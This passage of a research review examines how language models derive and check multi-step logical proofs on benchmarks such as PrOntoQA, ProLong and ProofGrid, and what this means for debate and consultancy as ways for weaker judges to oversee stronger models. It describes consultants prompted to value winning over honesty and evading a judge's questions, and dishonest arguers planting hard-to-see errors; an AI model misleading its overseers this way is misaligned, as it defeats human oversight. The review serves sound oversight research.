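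McGinness and Baumgartner also found that writing every required step was only weakly correlated with giving the right answer. The correlation was below 0.3 for all three models and close to zero in half of the cases. Saparov and He compared average accuracies across experiments, whereas McGinness and Baumgartner compared individual questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. When a model gets nearly every answer right, as GPT-4 did with the better prompts, there are too few wrong answers for a strong correlation to appear. McGinness and Baumgartner also count a sound derivation as incomplete if it skips a step.

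### Scores in 2026

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five inexpensive current models on 200 PrOntoQA questions. When the models wrote a short derivation before answering, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 98%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 99.5%, and GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash 100%. When asked only for the label, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 76% and the other four scored 100%. Canoğlu and Qara call the dataset saturated and use it as a sanity check.

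A model with a perfect score on 200 questions could still have an underlying error rate of up to about 1.5%, so small differences between these models could remain hidden. With written derivations, the same models average only 87% on ProofWriter's open-world questions and 65% on the hard portion of ProverQA, whose proofs take six to nine steps.

According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the original PrOntoQA's published questions stop at four to five hops, and its program cannot generate longer ones because it has only 17 names for kinds. The researchers rewrote that part of the program, enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names, and produced 500 questions at each of eight depths from 1 to 64 hops. Deeper problems are also longer, since a 64-hop chain needs at least 64 rules, so their depth curves combine the effects of hops and text length.

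On this extended set, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had to choose a label without writing any reasoning, averaged 53.1%. Chance is 50% and the eight depths count equally, so a model could get the same average by scoring 75% at one hop and guessing at the other seven. Training on problems with gradually increasing lookahead raised the average only to 57.1%. Saturation at five hops therefore depends on the model and on whether it can reason before answering.

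Another extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, adds rules with "and" and "or". *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) includes a four-hop problem of this type, in which Polly is a brimpus and the task is to prove that she is "a wumpus or an impus or a rompus". The proof goes from brimpus to grimpus, zumpus and impus, and the last step adds the two other alternatives. Being a brimpus also makes Polly a numpus, a dumpus and a jompus, but none of these leads to the goal, and the numpus branch continues for two more steps before it ends. Such problems require more search than the original chain at the same depth. There appear to be no published scores by depth for the strongest current models.

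### What saturation does to a comparison of protocols

Debate's advantage over direct judging cannot exceed the judge's unaided error rate. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were the judge and could write out a derivation, it would score about 98% alone, so debate could add at most two points. If it had to give a label immediately, the limit would be 24 points. But banning the judge from reasoning is artificial, and part of the gain from debate might come only from reading a derivation that the judge could have written itself.

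The same limit affects the comparison with consultancy. A judge who can solve the problem can ignore a dishonest consultant, so accuracy under assigned consultancy should also approach 100%. Debate's advantage would then be close to zero, even if debate were the better protocol for harder problems. Kenton and colleagues used a true/false version of PrOntoQA for their debates in 2024, when judges were typically weaker. With a current judge that reasons before answering, accuracy would probably vary little across the original range of one to five hops under any protocol.

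## ProLong: current reasoning models at depths up to 22

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim built the ProLong benchmark to find the depth at which current reasoning models break down. Its problems go down to depth 22, whereas the published ProofWriter and PrOntoQA questions stop at about 5. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026), they tested eight models released between February and April of that year, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. But ProLong's deeper problems are also much larger, so its depth curves don't isolate the effect of depth.

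### Working a program backward

Each problem is a short program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The following program has the same structure as one of the paper's examples, with readable names in place of letters like p and q:

```
may_borrow(P, B) :- released(B, P), member(P).
released(B, P) :- on_shelf(B), good_standing(P).
good_standing(P) :- fees_settled(P).
fees_settled(P) :- paid(P).

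on_shelf(atlas).   member(dana).   paid(dana).
on_shelf(novel).   member(erin).   paid(finn).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and P and B stand for any person and any book. The first rule means that a person may borrow a book if the book is released to that person and the person is a member. The last two lines list facts.

Suppose the query is whether Dana may borrow the atlas. Prolog answers by backward chaining, which starts from the query and looks for whatever would prove it:

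1. Dana may borrow the atlas if it is released to her and she is a member. Her membership is a fact.
2. The atlas is released to her if it is on the shelf, which is a fact, and she is in good standing.
3. She is in good standing if her fees are settled.
4. Her fees are settled if she has paid, which is a fact.

Every condition ends in a fact, so the query is provable at depth 4. The program also comes with an unprovable query, which ProLong's generator makes by copying the facts for new names and then changing one of the copied facts. Here that query is whether Erin may borrow the novel. It fails at the last step because the program contains "paid(finn)" instead of "paid(erin)". The model has to answer 1 for provable and 0 for unprovable.

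Each conclusion has only one rule, so a reasoner never has to choose between rules. This removes most of the search that caused text-davinci-002's errors on PrOntoQA. The programs contain no negation and no rules that refer to themselves. The model still has to find each rule and fact in a shuffled list and keep the arguments in the right order, since "may_borrow" puts the person first and "released" puts the book first.

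ProLong has 100 programs, and so 200 queries, at each even depth from 0 to 22. The next table gives the median program size at some of these depths.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proofs branch heavily, although the paper describes them as linear chains because they need no backtracking. Most rules have more than one condition, and many of those conditions need rules of their own. A provable query uses every rule in its program, so a typical depth-10 proof has 95 steps, whereas a ten-hop proof in PrOntoQA would have ten. A depth-22 proof has about 2,400 steps.

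### Accuracy by depth

All eight models are nearly perfect at shallow depths, so they can read Prolog. GPT-5.5 does best. Its accuracy stays high up to depth 16, then falls to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 is about as accurate through depth 12, but drops sharply between depths 14 and 16 and ends near chance at depth 22. Accuracy declines earlier for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and the three Qwen models.

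With 200 balanced queries, random guessing scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests, so GPT-5.5's 67% is clearly better than chance. It is still a poor result, equivalent to working out about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. An earlier version of the study, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, reported that all eight models it tested fell to chance as depth increased. GPT-5.5 is an exception, at least to depth 20.

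Nobody appears to have published ProLong scores for models released since April 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests abduction, or reasoning from observations to an explanation. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy falls from 78.5% when it writes two reasoning steps to 53.1% when it writes eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy falls from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. But the models determine how many steps they write, and they probably write more on harder questions, so the decline doesn't show that longer chains cause errors.

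### The bias toward "unprovable"

At every depth, half of ProLong's queries are provable, but many models answer "unprovable" more often as depth increases. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this a conservative bias. It is pronounced in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 nearly all of their answers are "unprovable". The bias is milder in GPT-5.5. The Qwen3.5 models instead run out of output tokens before they reach an answer, even at depth 10.

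A model can therefore score near 50% while giving the same answer to almost every query. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was at most 47%, and its "unprovable" verdicts did not help distinguish unprovable queries from provable ones.

ProLong suggests that models effectively give up when the proof becomes too long. Their output lengths give this some support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. A depth-22 proof requires about 2,400 rule applications and 3,200 fact lookups, which leaves fewer than four tokens for each, so the models cannot have written out the whole proof.

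Occasional oversights would produce the same bias without any giving up. Suppose a model overlooks each fact it needs with probability *e* and makes no other mistakes. If a provable query needs *n* facts, the model accepts it with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

About half of a program's facts belong to each query, so *n* is roughly 134 at depth 10 and 3,190 at depth 22. A single oversight makes the model reject a provable query, so with *e* at 0.1% it would accept 87% of provable queries at depth 10 but only 4% at depth 22. It would reject every unprovable query at both depths, because a fact really is missing and overlooking another doesn't change the verdict. This matches the finding that accuracy falls more steeply on provable queries. The calculation is too simple to fit the full curves, since it predicts 94% overall accuracy at depth 10, well above what most of the models achieved.

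The bias also appears outside Prolog. Juran and colleagues tested models on English problems with up to 20 steps that every proof must include. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 90% of the provable and refutable problems that needed one to three such steps, but only 13% of those that needed 13 or more. Its usual error was to answer "neutral", meaning that the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion. In every error the researchers traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text.

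How much this bias lowers a judge's accuracy depends on the protocol. A judge who rejects every argument scores 50% in assigned consultancy, but only 10% in open consultancy with a consultant who is right 90% of the time. The ProLong models solved the problems themselves and had no argument to read, so it is uncertain whether they would be this skeptical of a finished proof.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

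Al-Negheimish and colleagues also examined the reasons behind "unprovable" verdicts at depth 22. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning but only a summary of GPT-5.5's, because OpenAI doesn't release the full text.

GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries. In 34 of these cases, its summary named the fact that the generator had removed. In 21 the summary wrongly described something else as unsupported by the program, in 15 it was vague or incomplete, and in 14 the model gave only its answer. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query, it typically began the derivation correctly and then reported that a fact or rule was missing when it was present.

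DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right about more of the unprovable queries, 91 against 84, but its reasoning mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of them, or about 10 cases. It also wrongly rejected 97 provable queries, so it identified a real gap in roughly 5% of all its "unprovable" verdicts.

These counts are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 classified the reasons, including its own, and the researchers checked only 10% by hand. A summary may also leave out a fact that the full reasoning mentions, though this cannot explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low figure.

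One possible cause is that reasoning interferes with looking things up. *RecaLLM* (2026) compares how accurately models retrieve an entry from a list before and after solving a math problem. Retrieval is substantially worse afterward at every input length. The main difficulty is copying the value, since models often get it wrong even when the experimenters supply the correct key partway through the answer. A model that has worked through hundreds of rules may fail similarly when it looks for the next fact.

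A judge's correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that its stated reason is correct, at least on long problems. The reason is often much easier to check than the verdict. If a judge rejects Dana's query because the program doesn't contain "paid(dana)", a text search will show whether that's true. But as with ProofWriter's faulty proofs, a false reason doesn't show that the verdict is wrong, since GPT-5.5 stated a false obstacle in 21 of its correct rejections.

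### Separating depth from context length

In the original ProLong data, depth and context length (the number of tokens in the problem) have a correlation of 0.97. A regression on these data attributes nearly all of the decline to context length, but the correlation is too high to separate the two effects reliably.

The researchers therefore generated a second dataset in which queries of different depths share the same program. In the library example, one program could support a depth-1 query (are Dana's fees settled?), a depth-2 query (is she in good standing?) and a depth-3 query (is the atlas released to her?). They made 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10, each with a provable and an unprovable query at each of six depths, and tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models. The table shows the four models' average accuracy in percent.

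| Depth | Original programs | Tokens | Shared programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

Accuracy falls 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 when context length is held constant, and 29 points in the original set. The top row shows the effect of context length, with accuracy 14 points lower for the longer program even though the question is only whether a fact appears in the list. At depth 10, programs in both sets are about the same length, and the scores are about the same.

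In a regression on the new data, proof depth and context length both have significant effects. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.70 for depth (about 3.4 hops) and by 0.58 for context length. These figures are not directly comparable, because the shared programs vary in length only through how much their proofs branch. The length estimate therefore comes from a much narrower range of lengths than the original benchmark covers.

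Other studies disagree about why longer contexts are harder. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) finds that accuracy drops even when a model retrieves all the evidence it needs. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that most of the loss that grows with length in retrieval tasks comes from items similar to the right one. ProLong's programs contain many similar items, since the facts for the provable query have near-copies for the unprovable one. A near-copy such as "paid(finn)" is much more distracting than an unrelated sentence of the same length. The context-length effect in ProLong may therefore come partly from these near-copies.

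### Depth or total proof size?

The shared programs separate depth from context length but not from proof length. Proving a depth-10 query requires every rule in its program, typically about 95, whereas proving a depth-2 query requires only a few. The 17-point drop could come from the length of the longest path, the total number of steps, or both.

Results on smaller proofs suggest that total proof size matters a great deal. In the experiment by Juran and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every provable and refutable problem, including those with 20 necessary steps, even with low reasoning effort. Gemma-4-31B got 95% right at 13 steps or more. Some current models can therefore comfortably handle ten or twenty steps in a problem of modest size, so a low score at ProLong's depth 10 doesn't mean that a model cannot follow ten consecutive inferences. The extra text is only part of what makes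 larger proofs harder. Among Juran and colleagues' problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 58% at up to 7 steps to 17% at 13 or more.

Output limits make the deepest results harder to interpret. The models tested in ProLong could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. At depth 22, 64,000 tokens allow about 11 for each rule application and fact lookup, which is hardly enough to write a full proof. At depth 10, the same limit allows about 280, so it cannot explain the decline there for models that stopped well short of the limit.

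It is unclear why these models stopped early. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that models reason more briefly when the prompt contains irrelevant text, and that longer prompts halved the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning. In ProLong, however, Qwen3.5 is the exception, and its reasoning keeps getting longer as depth increases. The two results may differ because the extra text in ProLong is mostly part of the problem.

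The shared-program test also omits GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two best models, so the relative effects of depth and context length on them are unknown. The test covers only models that work from text alone. A standard Prolog interpreter runs even the largest ProLong program in about half a second, so a judge with access to one would have no difficulty at any of these depths.

### With reasoning switched off

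All of ProLong's models could reason at length before answering. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, so that they had to answer immediately, and accuracy collapsed after far fewer hops.

One of their two benchmarks uses chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which requires finding the director first. The prompt gives the facts under invented names, so that a model can't answer from memory, and mixes in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. They report results for three models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which all answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops. Kimi's accuracy then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek and Nemotron were at chance by six hops.

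Facts stored in a model's memory are harder to combine than facts in the prompt. When the models had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more, even though the researchers had confirmed that each model knew every individual fact in the chains. When the facts were in the prompt under their real names, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, higher than with memory or the prompt alone. This fits the PrOntoQA results, in which models did better with real animals than with invented ones.

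Detkov and colleagues' other benchmark gives the model a network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The same three models named a neighbor of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each hop in a Wikidata chain leads to one answer, whereas each point in the network has about three neighbors, and the model must also exclude points directly connected to the start. The number of hops a model can manage without writing therefore depends heavily on how much it has to track at each hop.

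Written reasoning helps because the model can read each intermediate conclusion at the next step. In the library example, a model that has written "Dana is in good standing" no longer needs to derive it while working out whether the atlas is released to her. The contrast between *ImplicitHop* and ProLong suggests a large effect, since reasoning models handle proofs with dozens of steps in ProLong. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and *ImplicitHop* has no results with reasoning switched on.

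The depth that models can handle without written reasoning is also increasing. In informal tests on 24 handwritten questions, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra answered some four- and five-hop questions without written reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed them. Still, for the open models that Detkov and colleagues tested, accuracy without written reasoning starts to fall within PrOntoQA's original range of one to five hops. If such a model had to judge without writing first, its accuracy could fall with depth on problems it would solve easily with written reasoning.

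## Checking a finished proof: does length matter?

The models in ProLong and *ImplicitHop* had to work out every answer themselves. A judge in a debate or consultancy instead reads a derivation that a stronger model has written. Strong models check long proofs about as well as short ones, at least up to about 150 steps, but they are better at rejecting a faulty proof than at finding its first error.

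### Deriving, checking and locating

Deriving means finding a proof from the premises, checking means accepting or rejecting a proof that someone else supplies, and locating means naming the first step that doesn't follow. A checker can reject the false derivation about Nell without knowing exactly what is wrong, but locating the error requires identifying the claim that every tumpus is a yumpus.

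In direct judging, the judge must derive the answer. In assigned consultancy, the judge can check the consultant's proof instead, because a proof of a wrong answer must contain a fault. A proof of a right answer may contain one too, as with ProofWriter. The judge can reach a verdict without finding the fault, but a judge who finds it knows what to ask the consultant. Checking also helps the judge choose questions in open consultancy, though a judge who skips it there can still score well by trusting a consultant who is usually right.

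In debate, the judge reads proofs of two opposite answers, so at least one proof must be faulty. Each debater has a reason to find the first invalid step in the other's proof and point it out. The judge then has to check only that step, unless a debater misses the fault or objects to a sound step.

### A proof-checking test with planted errors

Arkoudas and Batzoglou created a group of tasks called ProofGrid. One of them, PL3-PC, asks a model to check 300 proofs in propositional logic. Each step states a formula and lists up to five formulas from which it supposedly follows. Here is a miniature in the same notation, where "~" means "not" and "==>" means "implies":

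```
premise-1 := (~A2 ==> ~A1)
premise-2 := (A2 ==> A3)
premise-3 := A1

assume negated-goal := (~A3) {
  lemma-1 := A2 from premise-1, premise-3;
  lemma-2 := A3 from premise-2, lemma-1;
  lemma-3 := false from negated-goal, lemma-2;
}
A3 from (~A3 ==> false);
```

To prove the goal, A3, the proof assumes that A3 is false, derives a contradiction, and concludes that A3 is true. The real proofs take this indirect form because they come from automated theorem provers, which work by refuting the negation of the goal. The real proofs have a median length of about 72 steps.

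The researchers first made the proofs harder to read without making them wrong. They replaced some names, such as "lemma-1", with the formulas they stood for, and added irrelevant formulas to the lists that some steps cite. They then corrupted 53 of the 300 proofs, for example by negating the conclusion of a step, and used a logic solver to confirm that the corrupted step was invalid.

In the miniature, negating the conclusion of lemma-1 gives ~A2. That doesn't follow from the two cited premises, because both hold when A1 and A2 are true. Lemma-2 then also fails, since A3 doesn't follow from "A2 implies A3" and ~A2. A model that objects only to lemma-2 has correctly rejected the proof without locating its first error.

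A model gets credit for accepting a correct proof. For a corrupted proof, it must reject the proof and identify the first erroneous step, but a wrong explanation of the error is not penalized. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report how often the accept-or-reject verdict alone was right. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onward.

In a companion task, the same models write proofs for largely the same problems, so all three abilities can be compared. The table gives results for eight of the models, in percent. The figures for accepted proofs were calculated from the published totals and are accurate to about one percentage point.

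| Model | Wrote a correct proof | Accepted correct proofs | Rejected corrupted proofs | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 98 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 96 | 98 | 91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 90 | 98 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96 | 91 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 88 | 91 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 48 | 92 | 64 | 60 |
| o3 | 22 | 90 | 75 | 52 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 21 | 84 | 46 | 17 |

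All of these models except DeepSeek Reasoner locate errors more often than they write correct proofs. GPT-5.2 writes more correct proofs than Claude Opus 4.5 but locates fewer errors, so a model's skill at solving problems imperfectly predicts its skill as a judge.

### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

Only 18% of the proofs are corrupted, so a model that accepted every proof would score 82%. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou count only the corrupted proofs, accuracy falls for all 20 models that scored above 2% on the full set. The other four models reject nearly every proof and almost never locate the error, so they score close to zero on both sets.

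GPT-5.2 rejects 91% of the corrupted proofs but locates the error in only 64% of them, so about three in ten rejections point to the wrong place. Some of these may be right by chance, since the model also reports errors in 12% of the correct proofs. In others, it may have flagged a later step that failed because of the planted error, like lemma-2 in the miniature.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates the source of an error from the failures that follow it. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct derivations that a model accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error, so the score is low if either share is low. Applying this score to the table gives 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for DeepSeek Reasoner. DeepSeek Reasoner's ordinary accuracy is 72%, which mostly reflects its tendency to accept proofs.

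The gap between judging steps and locating the first error also appears outside formal logic. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which uses records of AI agents working with software tools, the strongest model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

### Accuracy by proof length

Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that proof length is not a strong cause of failure on PL3-PC for the top 12 models. They say this holds for proofs of up to a few hundred steps that are flat, meaning they have little nesting of assumptions. But their plot leaves out the only proofs with more than 150 steps, which are 15 proofs of De Bruijn formulas. The top models did worse on these than on the other families. The De Bruijn proofs also contain very large formulas, so length may not be the cause.

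The kind of problem can matter more than length. Apart from the De Bruijn proofs, the longest proofs in the set concern pyramids of tasks that depend on one another. Mistral's Magistral, one of the weaker models, scored 40% on these but only 3% on a family of problems about assigning pigeons to holes.

A flat accuracy curve is weak evidence about whether length affects how well models locate errors, because so few of the proofs are corrupted. If a model's rate of locating errors were 20 percentage points lower in long proofs than in short ones, its overall accuracy would fall by less than four points. The flat curve mainly shows that strong models do not reject correct proofs much more often as the proofs get longer.

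The result also concerns length, not depth. In one published example with 16 lemmas, the longest chain of dependencies has 12 links. Longer proofs are probably deeper on average, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou do not plot accuracy against depth.

Another ProofGrid task, PL1-PC, uses named rules of inference and shorter proofs, with a median of 29 lines. Accuracy declines only slightly with length for the top ten models, but more steeply for some of the other 14. Size affects writing proofs more than checking them. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) also finds that models write small proofs about computer programs well but become less effective as the proofs grow.

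### Errors per statement and errors per proof

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, tested error detection on PrOntoQA at one to five hops. They took correct derivations and negated each statement with probability one half. Nell's derivation, with its quoted rules, has seven statements:

1. Nell is a lempus.
2. Every lempus is a tumpus.
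3. Nell is a tumpus.
4. Every tumpus is a rompus.
5. Nell is a rompus.
6. Every rompus is spotted.
7. Nell is spotted.

After corruption, the third statement might read "Nell is not a tumpus". The model has to label every statement true or false. A statement counts as true if it holds in the problem, even if the statement before it is false.

The researchers compared several methods on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the simplest, the model is given a few solved examples and labels all the statements at once. Their own method, Veracity Search, starts with a rough set of labels and repeatedly tries flipping one. It favors labels to which the model assigns a higher probability in combination with the correct answer. Both methods are given that answer, which a real judge would not have.

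The share of statements labeled correctly stayed nearly constant from one to five hops for every method, but the share of derivations with every label correct fell as hops increased.

A constant error rate produces both results, because errors compound as they do in the simple model of ProofWriter's proofs. If a model labels each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it labels a fraction *q* of them correctly on average, however many there are, but it labels all *n* correctly with probability *q*^*n*.

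A derivation with *h* hops typically has 2*h* + 1 statements. At five hops, Qwen3-8B labeled 96.3% of statements correctly with Veracity Search and 67.8% with the simple prompt. If these rates apply at every depth, the formula gives the following predictions.

| Hops | Statements | All correct, search | All correct, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 5 | 83% | 14% |
| 3 | 7 | 77% | 7% |
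| 4 | 9 | 71% | 3% |
| 5 | 11 | 66% | 1% |

The measured values at five hops are 72% and 1%. With 100 problems per test, a six-point difference is within random variation, so the simple model fits well.

The formula fits less well when the planted errors are not spread evenly. When Kim and colleagues put all the errors in the second half of the derivation, Veracity Search labeled 94.7% of statements correctly. The formula predicts that 55% of derivations would be entirely right, but 75% were, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of derivations. When all the errors were in the first half, the simple prompt labeled 85.7% of statements correctly. The formula predicts that 18% of derivations would be entirely right, but none were.

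A constant rate doesn't imply a good judge, since labeling statements by coin toss would also give a flat curve, at 50%. Llama 3 8B with the simple prompt averaged 53%, close to chance.

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on labels from Veracity Search so that it could work without the correct answer. It labeled 95.6% of statements correctly at three hops and 95.5% at five, although all of its training examples had four hops. Working without the answer is closer to a judge's situation, but the model may have learned a shortcut. Some of the planted negations are ungrammatical, as in "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", so it could spot them by their wording without checking the logic.

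Errors that models make naturally don't have this flaw. On derivations that Qwen3-4B wrote itself, Veracity Search labeled 92% of statements correctly and got every label right in 50% of derivations. GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels, so they may contain mistakes. The search again used the correct answer.

### What a constant error rate means for a judge

A judge who reads a proof in order can make two kinds of mistakes. Let *u* be the probability of objecting to a sound step, and let *h* now be the probability of noticing an invalid one. If the steps are independent, the judge accepts a sound proof of *n* steps with probability

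(1 − *u*)^*n*

If the only invalid step is at position *k*, the judge locates it with probability

*h* · (1 − *u*)^(*k* − 1)

and rejects the proof, for whatever reason, with probability

1 − (1 − *h*) · (1 − *u*)^(*n* − 1)

The next table uses *u* = 1% and *h* = 90%, with the error halfway through the proof.

| Steps | Accepts a sound proof | Rejects a faulty proof | Locates the error |
|---|---|---|---|
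| 10 | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 96% | 55% |

The judge is equally good at checking individual steps in both rows. But when proofs are longer, it accepts far fewer sound proofs and locates fewer errors. It rejects more faulty proofs only because longer proofs contain more sound steps that it can object to by mistake. A test that measured only how often judges reject faulty proofs would wrongly suggest that length helps.

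Flat curves on PL3-PC are weaker evidence against compounding when the judge rarely rejects correct proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejects about 2% of them, which at a typical length of 72 steps corresponds to a *u* of about 0.03%. If errors compound, it should accept 99% of correct 20-step proofs and 95% of correct 150-step proofs, a decline that would be hard to see. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejects 12%, so its acceptance rate should fall from 97% to 77% over the same range, which should be noticeable.

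Arkoudas and Batzoglou observe that among the shorter proofs of PL1-PC, checking accuracy either holds steady as length increases or falls more slowly than it would if errors compounded with each step. This may be because false objections depend more on the kinds of steps in a proof than on how many there are. GPT-5.2 rejected some sound PL1-PC proofs because it misread a rule about complementary formulas (two formulas, one of which negates the other). But it accepted the same kind of step elsewhere, so the misreading was not consistent.

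The position of an error may also matter less for single steps than for longer tasks. In *MPBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning problems with images, accuracy on individual steps depends little on where the error occurs, but when models have to search for the right path, they generally perform worse the later the error comes.

### Why checking curves can be flat when ProLong's is steep

A written proof already contains every step. To check a step in PL3-PC, a model looks up the few formulas that the step cites and decides whether the conclusion follows. Later steps require the same kind of work as earlier ones, although the formulas they cite may be farther back, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

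A ProLong model has to produce those steps itself and keep track of the conditions it has not yet proved. It never has to choose between rules, so a written proof mainly saves the reader from having to organize the derivation and remember its intermediate conclusions.

ProLong proofs at depth 10 and PL3-PC proofs have similar numbers of steps. A typical ProLong proof at depth 10 has 95 steps, and the four models in the shared-program test averaged about 70% at that depth, in a task where guessing scores 50%. The PL3-PC proofs have a median of 72 steps, and the first five models in the PL3-PC table score between 84% and 96% overall. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ.

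Shorter inputs cannot explain this contrast. Without the De Bruijn proofs, a PL3-PC input averages about 6,900 tokens, including the instructions, while a ProLong program at depth 10 has about 2,500. GPT-5.5's accuracy on ProLong remains high up to depth 16, and input length could still explain its later decline, since programs at depth 16 have about 17,000 tokens, well beyond the usual range of PL3-PC.

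A more plausible part of the explanation is that the errors are easy to see. A careful reader can find a negated conclusion by checking one small inference. Even so, DeepSeek Reasoner accepted more than half of the corrupted proofs. Models can make equally obvious mistakes when they write proofs. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed nine leading models invalid steps from their own proofs in isolation, each model's average difficulty rating was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

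However, a dishonest consultant would choose an error that is hard to see. Neither PL3-PC nor the PrOntoQA experiment has an author trying to mislead the checker, so their flat curves may overstate accuracy in consultancy and debate.

Checking does become difficult in much larger and more complicated proofs. A harder version of PL1-PC has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with assumptions nested about five levels deep on average. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested the four models they considered strongest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%. Only nine of the proofs contain an error, so accepting every proof would give the right verdict on 82% of them. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on only 48%, so it rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct proofs.

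Compounding the per-step error rates from PL3-PC does not predict these results well. At the average length of 839 lines, it predicts that GPT-5.2 would accept only about 23% of the correct proofs, but the model's score implies at least 58%. It predicts about 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score implies at most 63%. The two tasks use different proof languages, so the error rate per step need not be the same. These proofs are also far longer and far more nested than those in PL3-PC, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and nesting.

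## Debate and consultancy on PrOntoQA: the 2024 Google DeepMind study

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges on several tasks, including PrOntoQA, and unlike the checking experiments, their study included attempts to mislead the judge. Judges chose between answers while stronger models argued for them, and half of the arguments defended the wrong answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but debate usually gave no clear gain over judging alone. The researchers do not report results by number of hops, and the way they built the answers probably makes depth matter much less than in the original dataset.

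### How the experiment worked

The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about 5 million calls to models. In three of the tasks, the debaters and consultants could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, called closed tasks, the judge had the same information as they did. The closed tasks were PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems, exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The ninth task combined text and images.

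Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, wrote the arguments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. All four are now several generations old.

In the three-round debates, both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's speech until the next round. They were instructed to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. For each speech, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. By default, the judge replied with only the number of its chosen answer, without writing any reasoning.

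Every question also had two consultancies, one for each answer. Kenton and colleagues reproduce one about when a computer program first beat a professional at Go. The consultant claimed it was in 1996. When the judge asked for the names of the program and the player, the consultant talked about the long history of AI in Go instead. The judge correctly rejected the claim.

The consultant had more encouragement to mislead than the debaters. Its prompt included the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and an instruction to consider why it should not concede. The debaters' prompts contained instructions to persuade the judge but did not include this advice. This difference in wording may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy.

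### Two derivations as answers

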